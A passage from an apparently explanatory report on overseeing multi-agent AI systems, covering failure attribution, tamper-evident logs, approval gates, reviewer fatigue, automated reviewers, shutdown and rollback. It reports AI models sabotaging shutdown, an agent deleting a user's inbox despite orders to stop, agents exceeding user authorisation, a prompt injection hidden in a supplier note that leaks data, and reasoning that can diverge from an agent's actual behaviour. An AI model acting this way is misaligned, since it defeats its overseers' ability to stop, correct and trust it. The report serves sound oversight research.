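Sometimes harm comes from many actions that were each reasonable, and no single step was decisive. Suppose the assessment agent estimates the value of food without receipts from a shared file of recent payments, then adds its own estimate to the file. If the average rises 1% a week, a typical payment of $180 grows to about $300 in a year. No estimate differs from the previous week's average by more than a few dollars, and correcting any one would barely change the overpayment. Reid and colleagues conclude that an organisation can attribute such an outcome only to the whole set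 of participating agents. They recommend deciding in advance which people are accountable for which parts of the system, so that accountability does not depend on finding who was at fault afterwards.

They treat missing records and hidden steps as problems that better record-keeping would solve. That seems right for missing records. For hidden steps, the experiments suggest that better records help but leave much of the problem unsolved.

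### How well software finds the decisive step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the task of finding which agent and step caused a run to fail, and provides a test for it. An agent's mistake at a given step is decisive if the run failed but would have succeeded had that step been corrected and the later steps followed from the correction. If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest counts as the cause.

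The Who&When dataset contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, each a team of agents for one question, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a system of five agents that engineers designed by hand, and some exceed 100 steps. Three experts labelled the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive step in each run, which took 84 hours in total, or a little under half an hour per run. They first marked 15% to 30% of their own labels as uncertain, then discussed those cases until they agreed.

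The researchers then gave the logs to language models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4o, and tested three methods. The model read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly narrowed the log to the half it judged to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log was best at identifying the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy, while reading step by step was best at finding the mistaken step, with 14.2%. Identifying the agent seems to require an overview of the run, while locating the step requires close attention to a small part of it. On the longest logs, all three methods almost never found the exact step.

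These results are from 2025, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. Two papers from 2026 report that reorganising the log before a model judges it gives much better scores on the same runs. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to turn the log into a graph. Each node describes a piece of work, including what the agent received and produced, and a link marks where later work reused something faulty from earlier work. A second model starts near the failure and follows the links backwards, much as the handler did with the freezer claim. It moves the blame to an earlier step only when the original log confirms that the fault came from there.

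*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) also traces errors through a graph, and separately looks for loops in which agents repeat an action without progress. Its method selects at most four suspect steps and asks a model whether repairing each one would have made the run succeed. The answers are estimates, because the method never reruns the system.

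The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method identified the right agent and the exact step, without seeing the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Longer logs: agent | Longer logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues, whole log, GPT-4o | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, step by step, GPT-4o | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
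| Bakish and colleagues, whole log, Claude Opus 5 | 67.2 | 46.4 | 50.0 | 22.4 |
| Bakish and colleagues, graph, Claude Opus 5 | 71.2 | 55.2 | 63.8 | 29.3 |
| Liao and colleagues, graph and loops, GPT-4o | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |

A newer model accounts for much of the improvement. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reads the short logs whole and finds the step more than three times as often as GPT-4o did. Organising the log also helps, especially with weaker models. When Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, without adding any information, the score of Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, rose from 20.6% to 48.4% on the short logs. A newer model does not always do better with a given method, however. Liao and colleagues got their best results from GPT-4o and lower ones from three more recent open-weight models.

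Even the best method on the longer logs gets the step wrong about two times in three. Its lead is only two logs out of 58 (32.8% against 29.3%), and all 58 come from one system. For the insurer, these scores justify using such software to suggest where a handler should look first, but not to decide which supplier pays for a mistake.

The scores are more useful when combined across many logs. Zhang and colleagues found that even their weak methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that caused the most failures in Magentic-One. The insurer could run similar software on a month of disputed claims to learn which of its agents needs attention, and leave each dispute to a person. Knowing roughly where the decisive step occurred may also be enough. Bakish and colleagues locate 84% of the decisive steps in the short logs to within three steps, though in a log of ten steps or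 fewer that window can cover most of the log.

Chen and colleagues measured how much it helps to record inputs and configuration as well as outputs. They collected 220 failed runs from three systems, one of them a single coding agent whose planning and tool-use parts they treated as separate components. A model that searched the full traces found the decisive step in 30% of cases, compared with 17% when the researchers removed the inputs and configuration. Rerunning the system from a suspect step, to test whether a correction changed the outcome, raised the figure to 33%. In these tests the model knew the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, it found the step in 26% of cases using the full traces. An insurer investigating a disputed claim often won't know the correct answer at the start.

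Some of the remaining error may come from the labels. Researchers score how far annotators agree beyond chance, with 1 meaning complete agreement. Chen and colleagues' experts reached 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step before discussing their differences. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports 0.91 for the decisive step in 400 runs that averaged 29 steps, but 0.67 in 86 coding runs that averaged 120. A program can't score perfectly where experts disagree about the right answer, and experts seem to disagree more on long technical runs, where an organisation would most want help.

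Larger datasets avoid some of this disagreement by creating failures on purpose. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a dataset of 12,326 failed runs. Its makers inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept the runs that then failed, so they know which step was decisive. But an inserted error may look different from its surroundings, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found such surface cues in Who&When Pro. In another dataset, AFTraj, which mixes inserted errors with natural ones, a simple classifier that reads one turn at a time tied with the language model GPT-4.1 overall, beating it on the inserted errors and losing to it on the natural ones. A high score on inserted errors is therefore weak evidence that a tool will find the mistakes an insurer's agents make on their own.

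These tests all assume that a decisive step exists, so they provide no evidence about the slow rise in food estimates, where correcting any single step would not have prevented the harm.

### Who writes the record

The insurer could ask its payment agent to write a short account of each payment, but the account would have the same weaknesses as the model's other output. An agent that misread a claim would probably repeat the error in its account. One influenced by an attacker might leave the payment out, and one that crashed halfway through a payment would write no account.

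Software outside the agent should therefore write the audit record. The harness, the policy engine and the payment service all handle the call, and none of them depends on the model's description of it. Chen and colleagues used a program that sits between the agents and the language model and copies every request, response and tool interaction. They did not have to change the agents, so an organisation could use the same approach with agents it bought. The agent's account should not have permission to change or delete what the recorder writes. Comparing records from two different systems also helps. If the bank lists a payment that no trace contains, some agent or person has a route to the money that the insurer doesn't know about.

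An administrator could still alter the log later. A common defence is to include in each entry a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the previous entry. Changing an old entry then invalidates every fingerprint after it. Someone who controls the entire log could recompute all of them, so the insurer would also need to regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a system that person cannot change. Even then, the method only exposes later tampering, so an entry that was false from the start will pass every check. Booth and colleagues asked the public how to log agents' actions and intent in a tamper-proof way and how to tie each action back to a person's authorisation, but their paper offers no answer.

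Intent is the harder of the two to record. Many models write intermediate text, often called a chain of thought, before they act. Reid and colleagues note that this text can differ from the strategy the model actually follows. They still consider it one of the best tools for understanding an agent's decisions, partly because on some tasks the model cannot reach the answer without writing certain steps down. The insurer should keep the text but label it as model output, not as the reason for the action. In the freezer claim, the handler found the error by comparing the email with the handoff, so her finding would stand even if the triage agent's text gave a different explanation.

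Monitoring this text can also make it less informative if developers train the model to avoid reasoning that the monitor flags. The training may remove the visible signs of a behaviour without removing the behaviour itself. Reid and colleagues therefore advise against using monitors' scores in any training signal.

### What full records cost

A model typically receives its whole context again at every step, so a log that stores each input in full repeats most of its content. If an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 words, the full inputs come to 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 5 million words. Storing each new passage only once takes 100,000 words. This loses no information if the organisation also records which passages the model received at each step.

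Traces make privacy harder to protect. If the insurer's trace includes everything its agents read, it contains medical reports, bank details and letters from people in distress. The trace may also be easier to access than the claims system, because engineers need it to fix faults. Limiting which agents can open a medical report does little to protect privacy if every developer can read the report in the log.

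Removing the content would protect customers, but Chen and colleagues could not reliably attribute 21% of cases, which suggests that removal would also hinder investigation. As a compromise, the insurer could keep identifiers, parent steps, amounts and approvals for years, and the text of emails and handoffs for a few months under tighter access, or longer for disputed claims. But the text might be gone before anyone notices a slow problem such as the drifting food estimates.

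### Records that nobody reads

Even a complete and accurate log prevents no harm until a person or a program examines it. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files in a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September. The access was later dated to 18 June, so at least one system had presumably recorded it at the time, more than six weeks before OpenAI found out.

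Better logs could have shortened only one of the delay's two parts. A program that compared each file access with a list of permitted locations might have raised an alert in June. The other part, the wait of at least ten days between OpenAI learning of the access and telling the government, depended on people's decisions. Besides a log, an organisation needs a named person who reads alerts and a deadline for informing those affected.

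Nobody can read everything that a busy system of agents records. The insurer could have software check every trace for specific signs, such as a blocked call or a payment without a matching approval, and have a handler read a small random sample in full. The random sample could catch cases like the freezer payment, which would have shown neither sign. Reid and colleagues also suggest tools that search, group and summarise traces. The section on monitoring groups covers the further methods needed to detect unusual behaviour across a group of agents.

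They also propose that organisations periodically test reviewers by asking them to reconstruct what happened in completed tasks, what evidence the agents used and where somebody could have intervened. The organisation measures the reviewers' accuracy, speed, missed handoffs and confidence. The insurer could begin with claims where it already knows what happened, such as F-2207, then move on to traces with hundreds of steps. Reviewers who are confident but wrong need particular attention, because they may lead the insurer to change the wrong agent and leave the faulty one running.

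## Human review and approval

In claim F-2207, the handler found the triage agent's mistake only after the insurer had paid. If the insurer had asked her to approve the payment first, she might have caught the mistake, depending on what information the request included and how many other requests she had to answer that day.

### Four levels of human involvement

A handler who uses a drafting assistant checks each letter before sending it. With an agent, the organisation has to decide at which points a person is involved. That person's role differs at each of IMDA's four levels of autonomy.

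| Level | What the person does | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | The handler allows each file lookup, letter and payment |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, and can pause the agent or take over at any time | The handler approves each payment and rewrites a letter when she dislikes it |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps, or steps in after a failure | The handler sees only second payments on a claim |
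| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, but may audit afterwards | A supervisor reads a sample of last week's claims |

One agent can work at several levels. The insurer's payment agent makes first payments by itself but needs a handler for a second one. In one of IMDA's case studies, Tencent sets the level separately for each action in its coding agent, CodeBuddy. The agent can read files freely, but its permission to edit them lasts for one session. Permission to run a particular command can last for a whole project. Teams can loosen these defaults for a prototype and tighten them where the agent can reach live systems.

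If an organisation lets its staff decide how much autonomy to give an agent, their choices may depend more on the person than on the work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked how much autonomy they gave the agent in each of 11 activities, such as planning and testing. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, and differences between activities explained only 2.1%. Most of the variation came from neither source. Developers who granted more autonomy did not compensate with closer checks, and they tended to approve more actions without looking closely.

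Every additional agent makes the first two levels harder to sustain. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115. One interviewee said of sub-agents' work that "you can't really perceive that". Reviewers then have to check plans and exceptions instead of single steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists several such practices, including human review of a plan before the agents start and warnings from the agents about irreversible actions. After a storm, a supervisor at the insurer might approve a plan to pay food claims of up to $300 in districts on the electricity network's outage list. That one approval could cover hundreds of payments, so one mistake in the plan could affect hundreds of them.

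### How an approval gate works

An approval gate holds an action until a person approves it. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, the major agent platforms have converged on the same basic sequence, in which the agent pauses before a consequential action, a person receives structured information about it, and the agent resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision.

The organisation first has to decide what triggers human review. IMDA suggests high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits that users set for themselves. At the insurer, these might be the refusal of a claim, a letter to a customer, a freezer payment three times the normal size, and any payment over $400 if a team leader has asked to see those. Unclear instructions could be another trigger. More than half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues wanted the agent to pause when their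 instructions were unclear. In the same survey, 65% had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, compared with 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

A trigger works only if the system recognises the action. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, used a language model to sort tools into categories such as spending and deleting, based on their names and descriptions. In a simulation that blocked one category at a time, the system allowed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. A trigger based on a fixed fact, such as the payment amount, avoids that kind of error.

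#### What the reviewer sees

A request for approval can look harmless because the evidence against it appeared several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name look ordinary, so a person who sees only the request has no reason to refuse.

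The researchers tested four versions of the approval screen on 80 volunteers, 20 per version. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| Approval screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The action's exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
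| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The evidence that rearranging the information helped is weaker, because after statistical adjustment the difference between the last two screens could plausibly be zero. When the violation depended on several linked steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either of these screens. Half of the requests were harmful, which probably kept the volunteers more alert than a handler who sees one bad payment in a hundred.

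The fourth screen quotes the user's restriction word for word and takes the action's details from a trusted recorder rather than from the agent. It states the combined effect in a sentence or two, with links to the recorded events so that the reviewer can check it. For claim F-2207, such a screen might have shown the policy's exclusion of breakdowns, the proposed payment of $240, and this sentence: "The only source for the power cut is the customer's email, which says 'probably'." The handler could have opened the email and asked a question before paying.

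The reviewer's answer can also take different forms. IMDA considers a simple yes or no enough for straightforward actions. It also suggests letting people edit an agent's plan, and requiring a written reason for high-risk decisions. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Amazon's Bedrock Agents service lets a person confirm the proposed action, or take back control to change its details or add context.

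#### Refusal, silence and enforcement

When a handler refuses a payment, the call fails, and the agent may propose the same payment in another form unless it is given the reason. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people reject a single action or rule out a whole approach. A refusal for "wrong account" should lead the agent to look for the right account, while "not covered" should make it stop pursuing the payment.

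Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting of the company's coding agent in which a program approves or refuses actions in place of a person. Each refusal goes back to the agent with an instruction to find a safer route and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, the system stops the agent and refers the decision to a person. If nobody is available, it ends the process.

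IMDA advises denying by default, so an action is refused if no reviewer responds. The insurer therefore needs a rota of reviewers that covers weekends as well as an approval step, or customers who claim on a Saturday will wait until Monday. An approval should cover only the action the reviewer saw. If the amount or the account changes afterwards, the system has to request approval again.

Human approval does not work if only the agent's instructions require it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Apparently, nothing in the mail system required her approval before a deletion, whereas the insurer's policy engine holds a second payment until a handler approves it.

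*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested agents that operate a phone and answer its permission pop-ups themselves. Step-by-step instructions to deny unnecessary permissions nearly eliminated excessive grants in every model tested, but the agents also granted far fewer of the permissions they needed.

### How many reviewers a gate needs

Suppose the insurer's three agents each take 200 actions an hour, and a handler needs one minute to review an action. The agents produce 600 actions an hour, which take 600 minutes, or ten hours, to review. The insurer would need ten people reviewing full-time to keep up with three agents. If it sends only a tenth of the actions to people, 60 reviews fill one person's hour. In general:

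reviewers needed = agents × actions per agent per hour × share sent for review × minutes per review ÷ 60

Ten and one are minimums, because they assume that nobody takes a break and that requests arrive evenly. If a handler can review attentively for 40 minutes in each hour, the figures rise to 15 and 1.5. Staffing depends as much on the time per review as on the number of agents. At the median times that Hossain and colleagues measured, 600 requests would need 2.7 reviewers with a short description and 5.5 with the fullest screen. But in that study, the short description also more than doubled the share of harmful requests that people approved.

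When a system takes 600 actions an hour, sending 60 of them to people for review is safe only if those 60 include the ones that matter. Permissions, fixed rules and later audits have to control the other 540.

A software company ran into this limit when AI increased its output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. Pull requests are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. When the company reached the goal ten months later, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

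As a result, the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share approved without a comment stayed at around 50%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without commenting roughly doubled. A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may have read it and found nothing wrong.

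The study's strongest method compares each developer's output before and after they adopted AI, using colleagues whose AI use did not change as a baseline. The review figures are simpler company-wide trends. Review declined as AI came to write about 90% of pull requests, but these figures are weaker evidence of the cause.

The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and AI-written changes did not lead to unusually many bug fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss unnoticed defects and code that becomes harder to maintain. Perhaps many of the lost reviews had caught little, or the AI reviewers caught the same things. The result offers the insurer limited reassurance, because developers can reverse a bad code change, but money paid to the wrong customer may be impossible to recover.

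Open-source projects show a similar pattern among the heaviest users. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a small number of prolific contributors may account for it. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

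Reid and colleagues call this condition oversight saturation and warn that it can last a long time before any failure exposes it. A saturated gate still records an approval for every action, so its log looks the same as the log of a gate with attentive reviewers.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Reviewers approve bad requests for two reasons that need different remedies. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too readily, can affect even the first request of the day. Better evidence on the screen helps against it. Approval fatigue builds up over many requests until the reviewer approves by habit, and a shorter queue helps. Reid and colleagues also describe a slower effect, in which people who oversee automated work may lose the skill to judge it. A claims handler who has not assessed a claim herself for a year may no longer notice an absurd repair estimate.

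Yan's main experiment suggests that reviewers make many mistakes even before they tire. In it, 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry each supervised an assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 people approved or denied every action, which took them under two and a half minutes on average. They approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the user's request. Twelve of the 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, and twelve let it read private messages.

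Another group first set standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing from three options: always allow, ask me, or never. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions referred to them. Setting rules in advance protected these people less than deciding case by case, mostly because most of the rules left the decision for later. The simulated day involved no real money or files, and Yan added participants to the rules group later without random assignment, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

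Evidence of fatigue comes mainly from software developers, who get approval requests all day. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code accept 93% of its permission prompts. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% of respondents said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". People tend to describe their own habits generously, so actual review may be less careful than these answers indicate.

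Many requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about agents and files, 105 of which involved the user's review. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt did not explain what would happen. For example, a request to run a setup script shows a short, familiar command, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

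Knowing the risks does not seem to make people more careful. Wu and colleagues surveyed developers and found that 70% of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. Being careful in one task didn't carry over to another either. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Likewise, a handler who corrects letters line by line may approve payments without close review.

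Developers who inspected a line-by-line list of code changes approved several risky types of action more carefully. They may already have been more careful people, or the list may have given them something concrete to check.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for people who had used it for around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. The Decoder, a news site, reported the same data under the heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Their interruption rate is nearly double that of the less experienced group, but they still let most turns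 run without interruption. The experienced users are also the ones who chose to keep using the tool, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone's judgement improved with practice.

### Testing whether review works

IMDA recommends tracking how quickly reviewers respond and how often they reject or change what the agent proposes, known as the override rate. It treats a low override rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, but the rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many requests were wrong. If the payment agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them wrong, and the handlers catch all 10, the override rate is 1%. If 100 requests are wrong and the handlers catch only 10, the rate is still 1%, but 90 wrong payments have gone out. Anthropic's 93% acceptance rate is ambiguous for the same reason, since most of the prompts may have deserved approval.

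For the same reason, Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. If the software turns a tired handler's tenth approval into a standing permission, it will stop asking for her approval.

Response times help mostly at the extremes. Approving a page of evidence in two seconds is a bad sign, because nobody can read that fast. A slow approval is much weaker evidence of careful review. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took longer with the full log than with the rearranged facts, but still approved more harmful requests. Comparing the same handler's reviews at different times, such as the start and end of a shift, is more useful. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching how acceptance rates change as people tire.

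Planted errors avoid the ambiguity, because the organisation knows the right answer. The insurer could run such a test as follows:

1. Staff write payment requests that look ordinary but contain a known fault, such as a cause of loss that no document supports.
2. The gate mixes them with real requests. It marks them where the handler can't see the mark, and never executes them, whatever she decides.
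3. The insurer counts how many faulty requests each handler approves, and how many sound ones she refuses. Without the second count, a handler who refused everything would get a perfect score.

A small test can't measure one handler's miss rate precisely. If she misses 5 of 20 planted errors, her true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. The insurer should pool results across the team, or collect them for months, before judging one person. Planted errors also cover only the faults that somebody thought of, and if they are too common, they will keep handlers unusually alert.

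The same tests can set a limit on each reviewer's load. If handlers catch most planted errors at 20 requests an hour and far fewer at 60, the limit should be near 20, and the agents should wait when the queue is full. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that requesting approval too often can produce a worse outcome than requesting it rarely, because by the time a harmful request arrives, the reviewer is already approving requests without checking them. Its results come from modelling, not a study of people, so they can't determine the right limit for a claims department.

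Limits on reviewers' workload work best alongside decisions about who reviews and for how long. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes rotating people between tasks, including versions of the same task without AI, and choosing reviewers with the expertise to judge the output. It also advises against using reviewers who benefit from approval. For example, a claims handler whose bonus depends on the number of claims she closes has a reason to check them less carefully.

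### Automated reviewers

If people can't review everything, another program can review some of it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of developers used AI to understand a pull request or guide their own review. Between 39% and 46% used it to write review comments with a person involved, and 13% to 23% let it do so autonomously.

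Anthropic's auto mode replaces the human approver for most actions. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. Other actions, such as running most commands or fetching web pages, go to a separate model for review. A fast first stage, tuned to block when in doubt, gives a yes or no. A slower second stage reasons about the action only if the first stage blocks it. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. The agent therefore can't persuade it to approve an action, and an attacker's hidden text can't reach it directly.

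Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had authorised the action. A request to "clean up the PR", for instance, does not authorise overwriting the project's history. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the 17% represents only about nine cases. The company calls using the reviewer a substantial improvement on no checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand.

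But few people seem to be that careful. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study approved 24% to 55% of harmful requests, and Yan's case-by-case group approved 40%. The tasks differ too much to rank people against the program, but its 17% miss rate is not obviously worse than that of ordinary human review.

Automated review also doesn't prevent mistakes by the human reviewer. In a third group of Yan's experiment, a model handled routine actions and referred doubtful ones to the participant. It correctly referred all seven unrequested actions, but participants approved 46% of them. The model reduced the number of requests from 18 to 10 without making people better at judging those that remained.

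Suppose 6 of the insurer's 600 hourly actions are harmful, and an automated reviewer performs as Anthropic's did. It would flag about five of the harmful actions and two or three harmless ones, so a handler would see about seven requests an hour. If she approved a quarter of the harmful ones, as Hossain and colleagues' best group did, roughly two harmful actions an hour would get through, one missed by the automated reviewer and one approved by the handler. If people reviewed all 600 actions and stayed equally careful, about 1.5 harmful actions an hour would get through, but the work would take five or six people. These are rough estimates. The rates come from different tasks, and nobody has shown that they apply to insurance claims.

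The calculation also assumes that the reviewing model's mistakes are independent of the agent's. If both run on the same model, they may misread the same invoice in the same way (see the section on handing over work). Attackers can also target the human reviewer. The *Singapore Consensus* cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks meant to wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

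A reviewing program can make some checks without relying on a model's judgement. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files an agent made from which others, and treats each new file as containing whatever its sources contained. When the agent tries to send a file, the monitor compares that history with the user's restriction. If the record is incomplete, the monitor returns "unknown", and its strict version blocks those attempts too. The monitor detected 89% of 120 violations, and for one agent it cut the share of harmful effects that actually occurred from 43% to 5%, while blocking little legitimate work. It can't judge whether a customer's story about a freezer is true, but it can show the handler that only the customer's email supports it.

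## Stopping agents and undoing their actions

In the previous section's estimate, a handler with an automated reviewer still let about two harmful actions an hour through. The insurer then has to stop the agent and repair the damage, which many organisations are not equipped to do. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. Where a stop was possible in principle but didn't happen, people usually lacked the technical ability rather than the authority. The 80% probably overstates the problem, because a database of harms leaves out systems that somebody stopped in time.

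### Five kinds of intervention

"Stopping" an agent can mean several things, and each leaves something running or unrepaired.

| Intervention | What it does | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Holds the agent before its next step and keeps its context, so it can continue later | Valid credentials, and calls that the agent has already sent |
| Cancel a task | Ends work on one claim | An agent that moves on to the next claim, and perhaps a half-finished file |
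| Revoke credentials | Makes other systems refuse the agent's calls | A program that still runs and may try another route |
| Isolate | Cuts the agent off from networks, tools and other agents | Work that it has already handed to others |
| Roll back | Restores records to their state before the agent changed them | An agent that may make the same changes again |

If the payment agent produces an unusual payment, pausing the agent gives a handler time to review it. If an invoice seems to contain planted instructions, the insurer should revoke the agent's credentials and isolate it, because the agent may already be following those instructions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends a similar series of steps, from slowing or pausing an agent, to isolating it, to shutting it down.

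### Shutting down an agent in order

Suppose that on a stormy Saturday a faulty update makes the insurer's triage agent record a confirmed power cut for every thawed-freezer claim, and the payment agent pays the claims. A supervisor notices and decides to shut down the payment agent.

She could tell it to stop, but the model might not obey. Perez cites tests of 13 models by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The situations were artificial and the models date from 2025. In another benchmark, built from realistic and harmless scenarios, models resisted shutdown at a rate of about 16%. Either rate is too high to rely on an instruction as a safeguard, but the insurer doesn't need the model's cooperation, because it can stop the surrounding program and cut off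 its access.

A planned retirement, which a later section covers, can take weeks. An emergency shutdown might go as follows:

1. The control system, which runs outside the agent, verifies who is giving the order. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.
2. The queue stops sending claims to the agent, and the policy engine blocks its payment calls.
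3. The identity system revokes the agent's credential and tokens and refuses to issue new ones. The payment service has to check for revocation at every call, because a service that reads only a token's expiry time will accept it until then.
4. Staff look for actions already under way. The bank may have received a payment call without answering it yet, so they mark that payment "unknown" and ask the bank before anyone retries it. They also cancel scheduled retries and queued messages.
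5. The platform saves the agent's context, memory and logs.
6. The platform ends the process and turns off automatic restarts.
7. Someone compares the bank's list with the trace to confirm that no further payments have left.

Software can complete the second and third steps in seconds, which leaves time to do the rest carefully. Ending the process first could cause new errors. If the agent has just paid a claim but not yet recorded the payment, the file still shows the claim as unpaid, and whoever handles it next may pay it again. Perez compares this to abruptly halting a chemical plant, which can release the gas the halt was meant to contain, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set order.

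Ending an agent's process without revoking its credentials is not enough. Many platforms automatically restart a program that has stopped, and the new copy can pick up the same credentials and continue. Another copy may already be running elsewhere, and anyone who has stolen the credentials can still use them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a safer arrangement in NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in isolated environments called sandboxes. Restarting a sandbox issues new credentials and invalidates the old ones.

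The insurer also has to prepare for stops it did not order. Perez lists six places where a stop can take effect: the model, the agent's connections to tools, the server running its program, the servers running the model, the processors beneath them, and the power supply. Different companies usually control them. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. An agent that depended on one of them could have halted halfway through a claim, so the insurer's records need to show staff how far each claim has got.

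### Undoing what the agent did

Shutting down an agent does not undo the changes it has already made. Organisations have three main techniques for dealing with these changes. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state at a known moment. A staged change is prepared by the agent but takes effect only later or after approval. A compensating action is a new action that offsets an old one, such as a request for repayment. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) treats rollback as returning to a checkpoint and compensating for effects that have already reached other systems.

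If the triage agent records the wrong cause of loss on 40 claims, those entries can be reversed. Restoring the whole database from a noon checkpoint would correct them but also erase everything handlers entered that afternoon. A better method uses the trace to find the 40 entries and restores only those. If handlers have since edited three of them, the software restores the other 37 and refers the three to a person. Staff then check separately which payments relied on the wrong entries.

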